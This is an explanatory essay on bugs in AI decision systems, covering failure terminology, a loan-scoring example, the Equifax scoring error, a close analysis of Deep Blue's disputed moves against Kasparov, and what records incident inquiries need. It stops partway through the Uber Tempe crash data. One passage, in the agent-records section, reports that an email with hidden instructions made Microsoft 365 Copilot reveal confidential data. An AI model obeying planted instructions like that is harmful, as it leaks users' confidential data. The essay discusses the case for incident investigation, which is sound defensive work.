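# Bugs in AI decision systems, and how to find out afterwards whether one changed the outcome

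## What counts as a bug in a system that learns

In everyday speech, a bug is a mistake in a computer program. When people have written the whole program by hand, finding a bug means finding an instruction that does not do what its author meant, and somebody can then correct it. Many of the programs that now score loan applicants, steer cars and answer questions are only partly written by hand. The rest comes from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the program's answers fit a collection of past examples. This is machine learning, the technique behind most of what is called artificial intelligence (AI). When such a program gives a bad answer, the cause may be a mistake in the handwritten part, or it may be the numbers, which nobody wrote.

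People usually ask about bugs after they have lost something and suspect a malfunction. It may be a loan, a job, or a chess match, as with Garry Kasparov's loss to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. To answer them, we need some idea of where things can go wrong and precise terms for the different kinds of failure.

### A loan-scoring system, link by link

A *decision system* is the whole chain that turns an input into a decision, including any human who acts on the result. For example, an online lender might use one to assess Mara, who earns 4,000 a month, has missed one payment in the past two years and wants to borrow 12,000.

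The chain starts with input data: Mara's answers on the form, her history from a credit bureau, and her income, which applicants either type in or allow a payroll company to send. Data can have the right format and still be false. Automatic checks can enforce a format and flag implausible values, but according to the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, no method can determine in general whether data are accurate.

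Handwritten code then turns the data into the quantities the model uses. For this lender, they are r, the loan divided by yearly income, and m, the number of missed payments. For Mara, whose yearly income is 48,000, r is 0.25 and m is 1.

The model is a formula: score = 700 − 40r − 30m. Mara scores 700 − 10 − 30 = 660. Training set the numbers 700, 40 and 30 by fitting the formula to earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid; nobody at the lender chose them. These numbers are the model's *weights*. Real scoring models take in more than two quantities, and a large neural network has billions of weights, but the weights have the same role.

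The settings around the model are the cutoff (600 here), the version of the model in use, and the default value for a missing answer. Numerical software and chips do the arithmetic, and they can also cause errors. The same sum can round slightly differently on two machines, and chip makers issue lists of design defects, called errata, for processors already on sale. Finally, a loan officer sees the score and approves or refuses the loan, usually in line with the cutoff.

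### From fault to failure

Now suppose that the payroll company sends Mara's monthly pay, and the code stores it as her yearly income.

| Step | Units read correctly | Monthly pay read as yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Figure received | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Yearly income in memory | 48,000 | 4,000 |
| r (loan ÷ yearly income) | 0.25 | 3 |
| Score | 660 | 550 |
| Decision at a cutoff of 600 | approve | refuse |

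Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, most carefully in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

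In Mara's case, the fault is a missing multiplication by twelve, which a programmer left out of the code for payroll figures. The fault lay dormant until the first such figure came in. That input activated it and put an error into memory, the 4,000 under "yearly income". The error spread to r and then to the score. The model failed when it delivered 550 to the loan officer. For the officer, that failure is an external fault, so the officer can follow every rule correctly and still refuse a good applicant.

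The chain can also break, for example if the officer asks for a payslip and notices the discrepancy. Avižienis and colleagues point out that systems often contain unintended redundancy of this kind, and that some errors disappear because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. So finding a fault in the code does not show that it affected Mara.

Other writers use the same three words differently. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts, also counts human mistakes as errors and treats a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. This nearly reverses the order of the first two steps. Readers of an incident report should check which usage it follows. Here, a fault is a defect in code, data, settings or hardware, and "bug" is the everyday word for a fault in code or settings.

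### Three refusals that look the same

Mara gets a letter refusing her a loan and giving her score as 550. Two other applicants, Tomas and Ines, get the same letter. Both want the same loan as Mara, earn the same monthly pay and have missed one payment.

Tomas is self-employed and left the box for an employer's telephone number empty. Two years ago a group of fraudsters also left it empty and never repaid, so a newer version of the model, trained on those loans, subtracts 110 points for an empty box. The code ran as written, and training worked in the sense that the weights fit the past loans. The penalty on self-employed people, which nobody asked for, is *learned behaviour*, meaning behaviour that comes from training and not from any line of code.

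Ines started her job in December. The lender's written policy defines yearly income as earnings in the last calendar year, which for her means one month's pay. The code implements the policy correctly, but the policy is a bad way to find out whether Ines can repay.

In Mara's case, the bug is in a specific line of code. The specification (the statement of what the program should do) calls for yearly income, but the code stores something else. An engineer can show the mismatch, correct the line and confirm that the score returns to 660.

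Nothing comparable exists for Tomas. An engineer could find the number 110 in a formula this small, but finding it would not show that it is wrong, because no document states what the right number would be. Lenders train models because nobody can write the rule down. Breck, Cai and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, say that tests for such systems are hard to formulate partly because a model's prediction behaviour is difficult to specify in advance. In a neural network, there may also be no single number to find. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) explains that an ordinary program's logic lies in its sequence of instructions, whereas a network's output depends on the weights between many simple units.

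The same paper makes a point that is awkward for anyone in Tomas's position: a wrong answer from a trained model does not by itself indicate a bug, since no such model is right every time. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) shows how easily this turns into an excuse. Imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. While it keeps to that figure, its developers can call each missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy drops well below it, they can blame a "bug", as though nobody had been careless. The excuse is weaker than it looks, because an expected rate of mistakes does not settle what caused a particular one. Tomas's refusal has a definite cause, the penalty for the empty box, and removing the penalty would remove the failure. That makes it the *root cause*, even though the records of the fraud were accurate and the system contains no fault in the strict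 sense. (Had the lender's staff marked honest borrowers as fraudsters, there would be a fault as well, in the training data.)

Ines's case resembles Robodebt, a large scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It spread a person's income evenly over the financial year and, as ANU Reporter describes, based "debts" on the gap between that average and what the person had reported while receiving payments. Suppose someone earned 26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job. The average over 26 fortnights is 1,000, so the calculation credits them with 1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment, even though they correctly reported earning nothing. Flawless code would have produced the same false debts, because an annual total cannot establish what anyone earned in a given fortnight. That was the core of the legal objection,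 as the Australian legal magazine LSJ reported it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

Avižienis and colleagues do count such cases as failures. They judge failure by what the system is for, not by the document that describes it, and they call the defect in the document a specification fault. They acknowledge that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". The lender might reply to Ines that caution about new employees was the whole purpose of the policy, and inspecting the code would not settle that argument.

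### Reliability

One refusal is hard to judge alone, so engineers also ask how often a system fails. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute NIST, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers express reliability as a failure rate, together with the conditions under which that rate holds.

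A failure rate depends heavily on the conditions under which it is measured. Say the lender handles 20,000 applications in a month, 40 of them with payroll data, and the unit mistake spoils the score in all 40. The failure rate is 0.2% over all applications and 100% for those with payroll data. Both figures are correct, but a manager who reads only the first will think the system works well.

Reliability is also different from capability or average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as changing files or placing orders) and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures, outcome consistency, is how often repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the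 task scores (2p − 1)², and the measure averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that fails every time gets a perfect 1. Mara's lender would score very well, because its fault spoils the same applications in the same way on every attempt. Consistency makes a fault easier to investigate but doesn't show whether there is one, which is presumably why Rabanser and colleagues combine it with other measures.

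### Output, outcome and silence

The *output* is what the system produces, such as a score, a chess move or a text, and the *outcome* is what then happens in the world. A fault can change the output without changing the outcome. For example, an applicant with Mara's income and loan but four missed payments should score 570 but gets 460 because of the unit mistake. The lender refuses the loan at either score. Mara's own decision is a *flip*, which means it would be different without the fault.

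The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes a very similar case at Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores and mistakenly put test code into live use. Some inputs that depend on dates, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one, so the scoring models ran on wrong inputs. The mistake lasted until 8 April according to the CFPB, or 6 April according to Equifax. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including about 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

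The CFPB did not say how many of them lost a loan, only that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Equifax (2022) said that only a small number of those whose scores had shifted may have received a different decision, since lenders also weigh savings, employment and existing debts, among other things. That claim is self-serving, but the logic is sound. The company's count of altered scores cannot show how many decisions changed, because lenders made those decisions under their own rules. A class action has since led to a $100 million settlement, which a federal court provisionally approved in August 2026. According to *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, it covers about four million people whose scores or related data the error allegedly affected and the company passed on. Membership depends on those scores and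 data, so nobody has to show that the error changed a lender's decision. Equifax denies wrongdoing, Kiplinger reports, and the hearing on final approval is due on 22 January 2027.

A score that is 25 points too low looks like any other score. A plausible wrong result with no error message is a *silent failure*. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent failure" for a system that emits nothing at all.) Systems built on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, are especially prone to silent failures. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) sorted user reports of bugs in four widely used agent products and toolkits by symptom, and silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a worse kind, in a personal assistant that the paper's author built and runs.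 When a component produces an error, the language model turns it into fluent, believable text for the user. This happened even though the assistant had 4,286 automated tests, but one system doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Repeating, tracing, explaining

Suppose Mara complains. The lender can *repeat* the decision by putting the same application through the same system, which gives 550 again. That rules out a passing glitch but doesn't show whether 550 was right. Repetition is not always so easy. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults surviving in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of circumstances and can't be reproduced on demand.

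The lender can *trace* the decision by following the values from link to link: 4,000 received, 4,000 stored as yearly income, r = 3, score 550. This shows where the fault is, if someone kept the intermediate values.

Or the lender can *explain* it by saying that the loan was too big for Mara's income, since the largest deduction came from r. That is true of the model but false about Mara, and she could receive this explanation in a letter without anyone noticing the unit mistake. NIST draws similar distinctions between what happened in a system, how it reached a decision, and why it reached that decision and what that means for the user. Someone can answer the last question correctly without examining what happened.

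An inquiry into a suspected bug therefore has to take its questions in a certain order:

1. What happened? Which figures came in, which version of the code and model ran, what score came out, and what did the officer do with it?
2. Does it happen again when the same application goes through the same system?
3. Where is the cause: in the data, the code, the weights, the settings, the hardware, the policy or the officer's judgement?
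4. Did it matter? Would Mara have got the loan without it?
5. Can it be proved to somebody who does not trust the lender, or does not trust Mara?

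## A worked case: Deep Blue against Kasparov in 1997

Between 3 and 11 May 1997, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played six games in New York against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. According to a popular story, a bug decided the match. In this account, Deep Blue played a senseless move late in game 1, Kasparov mistook it for a sign of very deep calculation, and the worry led him to lose game 2 and eventually the match.

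In game 1, Deep Blue played a senseless move that two of its builders have attributed to a bug. A day later, in game 2, it played a move so good that Kasparov suspected a human had chosen it. The good move is easier to explain, because anyone can follow how Deep Blue chose it almost minute by minute, while the published accounts of the bad move aren't quite consistent.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

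Deep Blue looked ahead through its possible moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on, and scored the position at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' technical paper, describes the score as essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 features, from a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. The team set most of these values by hand, whereas later game programs such as AlphaGo learned to play through training. In searches longer than a minute, the machine's 480 special chips examined 126 million positions a second on average.

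Deep Blue searched in passes, each deeper than the last, and each pass produced a preferred move and a score. If a deeper pass found a strong reply that the previous one had missed, the preferred move's score dropped.

Deep Blue's choice of move also depended on the time available. The players had two hours for their first 40 moves, or three minutes a move on average. Before each search, Deep Blue set a normal time target and a "panic" target of about a third of its remaining time. When it reached the normal target, it usually played the best move found so far. But if that move's score had just fallen by 15 points or more from the previous pass, the search continued until it found a move within 15 points of the old score, finished the pass or reached the panic target. According to Campbell and colleagues, it reached the panic target only once in the match.

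Two features of this design made faults hard to find. First, Deep Blue was not deterministic. Its processors shared out work in an order that depended on small differences in timing, so it could search the same position differently on two occasions. Second, the search hid mistakes in the code. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, said in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006) that a chess program could contain horrendous errors and still "always do something reasonable".

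### The rook move in game 1

By move 44 of game 1, Deep Blue, playing Black, had a lost position. It played 44...Rd1, moving the rook to the square d1 on Black's 44th turn. Kasparov then pushed a pawn to within one step of becoming a queen, and the game ended.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, gives one account in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). A contributor to the online chess programmers' discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the relevant passages. Campbell gave the other account to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), and a reader copied that passage onto the Chessgames page *Deep Blue (Computer)*.

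| | Hsu | Campbell, as Silver reports him |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier appearance | A training game in which Deep Blue Jr, a smaller version, threw away a pawn | A test game earlier in 1997 |
| What went wrong | A fault in the handling of time control | The program could not select a move, so a fail-safe picked one at random |
| Intended move | ...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game | None given |
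| Repair | Joseph Hoane fixed it that night, after it "had haunted us for over a month" | The team fixed it the next day; they had thought it was fixed already, but had missed one case |

The two men agree that there was a fault, that the team had seen it before, and that someone fixed it straight after the game. They differ on what happened inside the machine. If the search had settled on ...Rf5, something must have lost or overridden that selection. If the program had selected no move, it is hard to see in what sense it "intended" ...Rf5.

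They could be reconciled if a timing fault discarded the search result at the last moment, leaving the fail-safe with no move to play. But that is a guess, and the quoted passages include neither the faulty code nor the log entry for the move. The time-control section of the builders' technical paper doesn't mention the fault either.

"Random" is ambiguous too. A programmer may have written a fail-safe routine that picks any legal move when the program fails to choose one, or the program may have played whatever was left in memory. Silver describes a fail-safe. When Hsu calls the pawn loss in the training game a "random move", he could mean either. The difference matters to anyone looking for the root cause, because if a fail-safe worked as designed, the fault would be whatever left the program without a move.

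Both accounts imply that the bug changed Deep Blue's move but not the result of the game. Campbell considered the game already lost, and Hsu says only that ...Rf5 would have prolonged it. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that later analysis found an earlier chance for Deep Blue to draw, after the queens were exchanged around move 35.

### The bishop move in game 2

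Deep Blue had White in game 2. At move 37, many spectators expected it to play Qb6, a queen invasion that seemed to win a pawn. It instead played the quiet Be4, which put a bishop in the centre and left Black with no active play. Kasparov said that only the world's top players could find such a move.

The log for this move is public, and the chess programmer Robert Hyatt copied it into the forum discussion. Without the line-by-line continuations it comes to this:

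| Pass | Preferred move and score | Time (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6, 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6, 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Qb6 drops to 32; Be4 scores 37 | 182 |
| 12 | Time-out during the pass; Be4 still at 37 | 199 |

For two passes, Deep Blue's top choice was Qb6, the move the spectators also preferred. On the eleventh pass, the search went one step deeper and the score of Qb6 fell by 23 points. The program then tried the alternatives, and Be4 scored five points higher. Be4 had already appeared as White's fourth move in the lines Deep Blue calculated after Qb6 on the ninth and tenth passes, and the eleventh pass moved it up to first.

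The log also makes it possible to work out, with near certainty, how long Deep Blue spent on the move. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who wrote about the match soon afterwards, say it took roughly 15 minutes. But if T counts seconds, as it appears to, the search took 199 seconds, or 3 minutes 19, which is about the average allowance. The entry ends with "3/37:56", most naturally read as three moves to go before move 40 and 37 minutes 56 seconds left on the clock. Deep Blue would then have started the search with about 41 minutes left and a panic target of a little under 14 minutes, so a 15-minute search would have exceeded even that target.

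The 15-minute figure is probably wrong for move 37 and may belong to move 36. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that the watching grandmasters had expected Qb6 at move 36 as well, so the two decisions would have been easy to mix up. The difference between the clock entries for moves 36 and 37 gives the time Deep Blue used on move 37, so those entries can be used to check the figure.

Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation for the switch matches the log. They say that Qb6 won material but gave Kasparov a good deal in return, that Be4 kept the gains without the drawbacks, and that the search was deep enough to show all of this. Hyatt goes further and denies that Qb6 won a pawn. When he ran the position on his own program, Crafty, it scored Qb6 at more than a pawn until its 23rd pass. The score then fell to about half a pawn, and Crafty switched to Be4 within half a minute.

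The log shows why Deep Blue played Be4 on 4 May 1997, but not that it would have done so every time. The margin was only five points, a twentieth of a pawn by the usual convention in chess programs, and Deep Blue did not search the same way every time. A contributor whom Hyatt quotes says that most later programs find Be4 within seconds but then switch back and forth, and guesses that Deep Blue might have returned to the queen move if it had had longer. Campbell and colleagues reran the position before move 37 on Deep Blue Jr to measure how deep the search went, but they do not report which move it chose.

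Some of what looked like long-term planning in game 2 also came from a number set by hand. Chess players value a rook on an open file, one with no pawns in the way. Deep Blue's builders had added a refinement that gave a rook about half the open-file bonus when the pawn in front of it was in a position to capture and so open the file. They describe this feature as critically important in game 2.

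### The draw that both sides missed

Deep Blue finished game 2 badly. Kasparov resigned after its 45th move, Ra6, but analysts soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, starting with 45...Qe3. Schaeffer and Plaat report that his team told him at lunch the next day, and that he agreed after thinking for five minutes.

In the 2003 documentary *Game Over*, the chess journalist Mig Greengard blames 44.Kf1, the king move just before the rook move 45.Ra6. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, a 2012 forum post, gives computer evaluations that suggest the rook move was the bigger mistake: White is ahead by 2.20 pawns with the right king move, by 1.57 after 44.Kf1 and by nothing after 45.Ra6. Hsu discusses the rook move under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins".

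Kasparov found the missed draw even harder to accept than Be4, because he couldn't understand how a machine that calculated so much had overlooked a draw he considered simple. The draw was hard to establish. One of the people who worked it out recalls in *Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1997 game 2* that several of them needed all night and every computer they had to convince everyone. Schaeffer and Plaat put the drawing line slightly beyond the depth that Deep Blue could search, whereas the case for Be4 lay within it. Missing the draw therefore reflects a limitation of the search and doesn't point to a bug or a human helper. Neither 44.Kf1 nor 45.Ra6 has anything to do with the fault in game 1, which, if the builders are right, Hoane had repaired before game 2 began.

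### Two moves become one

When Silver's book came out, some journalists confused the two moves. Finley (2012) wrote in *Wired* that Kasparov and others blamed the defeat on a single move, which some people placed late in game 1 and others early in game 2. Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's description of it as a refined move of "defending while ahead", then attributed the move to a bug.

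Seirawan cannot have meant 44...Rd1, because his remark describes a player who is ahead, and Deep Blue was losing game 1. The remark fits 37.Be4, which was meant to deny Black any counterplay while White stood better. Seirawan also made it in 2001, long before Silver's book linked the bug to Kasparov's defeat.

Finley makes a second mistake by presenting the sentence in which Kasparov concludes that the odd move "must be a sign of superior intelligence" as something Campbell told Silver. In the book, it is Silver's own narration. Campbell said only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand" the machine, and that Kasparov did not come up with the theory that the move was a bug. UALR Public Radio (2014) likewise used Campbell's story to explain what had happened in game 2, and told listeners that the match was the best of five games.

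These mistakes all make the bug look more important. Kasparov said that the brilliant move rattled him, so if it were also the buggy move, the bug would have rattled him. But the buggy move was a different one, the rook move, and anyone who claims it had an effect needs separate evidence.

### Did the bug win the match?

Silver thinks the bug was "likely" what allowed Deep Blue to win. His argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

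That the bug produced the rook move is well supported. Hsu and Campbell both say so, in accounts that differ enough to suggest that one did not simply copy the other. Hyatt at first called the idea nonsense, on the grounds that nobody would program a chess computer to play a random move. When another contributor quoted Hsu's book, he withdrew that. (He had proofread the manuscript about ten years before and had forgotten the passage.)

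The evidence for the next link, from the move to Kasparov's belief, is much weaker. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, Kasparov puzzled over the move all evening, checked it with his own chess computer, and decided that Deep Blue had seen a long losing sequence that he had not. That may be true, but neither this account nor Silver's passage quotes Kasparov saying it. Hyatt, who maintained this part of his objection, had never seen such a statement from Kasparov and called the whole connection "idle speculation".

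In a statement after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat reproduce, Kasparov himself called game 2 the decisive one and said that it had left a scar in his memory. He singled out the machine's refusal of a short-term advantage, when it chose Be4 over Qb6, and described this as "a very human sense of danger". He did not mention the rook move. Schaeffer and Plaat saw him come down to the auditorium exuberant after game 1, and in their view Deep Blue's play had exactly matched his expectations. His website does repeat Silver's claim, on a page titled *Man vs Machine*, but the text still has a "citation needed" tag. It looks copied from an encyclopedia and shouldn't count as his testimony.

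If Kasparov did read a plan into the rook move, that was reasonable. Campbell told Spicer that the builders often made the opposite mistake. They would see an ugly move, assume a bug, investigate at length and find that every other move lost. Once the program was strong, he said, a strange move was almost always a good one. Anyone who knew that would assume a strange move had a hidden reason. That assumption is wrong in the rare case where there is no reason, and a strong chess player can nearly always invent one. Hyatt seems to have done so. Before he accepted that there had been a bug, he suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see. Another contributor pointed out that this implied an incredibly deep search, and so made Kasparov's supposed error easier to believe.

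Even if Kasparov went into game 2 with an exaggerated idea of the machine, it does not seem to have changed how he played. He chose a closed, passive opening because chess programs tended to handle such positions poorly, a sensible plan against an ordinary computer. After game 3 he said that he "knew" how computers played and so could not understand Be4. He would have found the move less puzzling if he had already believed in the machine's superior intelligence.

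Kasparov's resignation is the best evidence for Silver's side. A player who trusts the machine to have seen everything may not look hard for a draw. But other people also thought the position was lost until analysts had studied it overnight, and by the time he resigned, Deep Blue had outplayed him for a whole game, which was enough reason to trust it. The rook move could have added to that trust, but nothing shows that it did.

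If Kasparov had drawn game 2 instead of resigning, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Game 2 probably affected him psychologically too. He said that it had kept him from concentrating as usual afterwards, and Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as dejected and shrugging off missed wins in game 4.

But Game 6 fits the story badly. Kasparov lost it in 19 moves after playing 7...h6, which allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov later explained, in a quote included in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he knew about the sacrifice but believed that machines don't give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain. He concluded from Deep Blue's immediate reply that the team had stored the move in advance. By that account, he lost the deciding game because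 he took Deep Blue for an ordinary computer, which is almost the opposite of what he is supposed to have believed because of the bug.

The story is true only if all four links hold. If we accept the first and last links and give each of the middle two a 50% chance, the whole story has a 25% chance of being true. Even 50% seems too high for the step from the rook move to the resignation.

### Waiting for the logs

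Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue in game 2. A newspaper report from the end of the match, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, says he renewed his request for a printout of the logs, particularly those for game 2. IBM had agreed the day before to place a copy with a neutral party. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the team, denied that the computer had received human help during the games. Kasparov was not persuaded, and said there was "probably no way to prove" that the machine had chosen any particular move.

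IBM published the complete logs in 2000, in a raw version and a more readable one, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*. IBM may have had an ordinary reason for holding them back during the match, since a future opponent could have learned from them how Deep Blue weighed its moves. That reason no longer applied by 2000, because the company had turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

The delay did IBM no good. Publishing the four lines for move 37 within days would have answered Kasparov's main question while people were still making up their minds. Instead, the accusation had three years to become established, and publication did not end it. *Game Over* repeated it in 2003, and in a 2005 interview Kasparov still said that IBM had "committed a crime against science". He softened only after research for his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), saying in a podcast at the end of 2016 that his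 respect for the Deep Blue team had grown.

A log that the accused party releases after three years is also weaker evidence than the same log released on the day of the game, because a suspicious reader can say that somebody edited it. The entry for Be4 holds up fairly well against this objection, since Hyatt could give the position to a program that IBM had never touched and see the score of Qb6 fall in the same way. That shows a machine could find the move unaided, which Kasparov had doubted, but it doesn't rule out human interference. 44...Rd1 can't be checked this way, because the fault existed only in Deep Blue's own code and another chess program can't reproduce it.

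## Keeping the record a later inquiry will need

Hyatt could explain why Deep Blue played Be4 because the machine's log included the score from each pass of its search. If IBM had stored only the moves, nobody could have explained the move.

The *record* of a decision is everything stored about it when the system makes it. Much of what isn't stored then can't be recovered later. A month after refusing Mara, the lender may have retrained its model and overwritten the old weights, and the credit bureau will have updated her file. The intermediate values disappear from the computer's memory almost at once. The lender therefore has to choose what to keep before it knows of any fault.

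### What to store

| Item | A question with no answer if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact input, as it arrived | Did the payroll company send the wrong figure, or did the lender misread the right one? |
| Versions of the model and code | Was the missing multiplication by twelve already in the code on the day Mara applied? |
| Instructions and settings | Was the cutoff 600 that day, or had someone raised it? |
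| Random seed | If a second attempt gives another answer, has the fault gone or has chance intervened? |
| Intermediate values | At which step did 4,000 a month become 4,000 a year? |
| Calls to outside tools, and their replies | Did the credit bureau return a bad history, or no history at all? |
| Hardware and numerical software | Could rounding on that machine have pushed a score just below the cutoff? |
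| What the human saw and did | Did the loan officer ask for a payslip, or only read the score? |

The lender has to keep the original input message, not just a processed copy. If it keeps only its database entry, "yearly income: 4,000", an inquiry can't tell whether Mara mistyped her income, the payroll company sent a wrong figure, or the code misread a correct one. An original message from the payroll company reading "4,000, monthly" would show that the code misread a monthly figure as yearly.

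Recording versions takes little storage, because the lender can store each version of the code and weights once and put a short reference to it in every record. This works only if nobody later replaces the files under the same name.

The *random seed* matters for systems that use chance, such as language models, which usually pick each next word partly at random. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

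Instructions are easy to leave out of the record because they are neither code nor weights. In May 2025, xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, and Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to show how such instructions can cause a failure. Anyone who had the model's weights but not that day's instructions would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

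### Agents need a longer record

Mara's lender takes one input and produces one score. An agent may read a dozen web pages, run some code, fill a shopping cart and pay, and each step changes what it works with in the next. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore proposes that an incident report describe the agent's whole trajectory, including its message history, the systems connected to it and everything the model could read. The report should also state how much the agent could do without asking anyone, which can vary by step. For example, a user might let an agent read email freely but insist on approving payments.

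Ezell and colleagues give the most detailed list of what to record. They want a log of each component's inputs and outputs, because an agent consists of one or more models plus *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that passes text between a model and its tools. If a coding agent leaves a bug in place, a log of only the agent's overall inputs and outputs can't show whether the model ignored an error message or the scaffolding never passed it on.

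They also ask for the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's own log may not contain this. In their example, someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier browser session, so snapshots from the current session would not show who had agreed, or that anyone had.

In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Without an internal record of the incident, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed it anyway. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Even the reasoning would not be conclusive because, as they note, it does not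 always match how the model reached its answer.

Tests of AI agents need records too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the log of a test run into inputs, execution and outputs, and labels each part with the component that produced it. It also recommends logging what the grader received, the marking scheme and the grade. This is sound advice outside testing too, because a program or loan officer that judges an output can judge it wrongly.

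How to do all this at scale is unsettled. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists collecting, versioning and storing the information efficiently as open research problems.

### Storage, sampling and privacy

Storing records of simple decisions is cheap. If a system makes a million decisions a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text, the records take up 20 gigabytes a day, or about 3.6 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing those six months of records costs about $73 a month. An agent that reads long documents might need 5 megabytes per task, 250 times as much. At the same volume of work, six months of its records would take up about 910 terabytes and cost about $18,000 a month.

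A company can save money by keeping only a random sample of its records. This is enough to estimate how often a common failure occurs, but it is nearly useless for investigating a particular complaint. With a 1% sample, there is a 99% chance that Mara's record no longer exists. Sampling can also miss rare faults. In the earlier example, the unit mistake spoiled 40 of the lender's 20,000 applications in a month. The chance that a 1% sample contains none of those 40 is about 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

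A lender that kept every refusal but only a sample of approvals would still have Mara's record. It would have only some of the records affected by the opposite mistake, reading yearly pay as monthly, which leads the lender to approve loans that people can't repay.

Cars often record continuously, overwrite the old data, and save the last few seconds when something happens. This works only if the system can detect the event that should trigger the save. A car can detect a collision, but a lender's computer can't detect a wrong refusal that looks exactly like a right one. Records of silent failures will therefore exist only if the system stores records routinely.

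The stronger objection to full records is privacy. In six months, the system above would produce 182 million records of people's incomes and debts, which a thief or a curious employee could misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. They also suggest storing everything for a default period, and for longer if someone opens an investigation. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

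An extension helps only if someone notices the failure in time. Thirty days is enough to notice that an agent has emptied a bank account, but probably not that a credit score is 25 points too low. The person affected may discover that only after comparing loan offers months later, if at all. The same paper also suggests keeping logs longer wherever the stakes are high, such as in financial decisions, without waiting for a complaint. This seems better suited to silent failures.

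### Tempe: a record of what the software took her for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators data covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. From these they rebuilt the last seconds:

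| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
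| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

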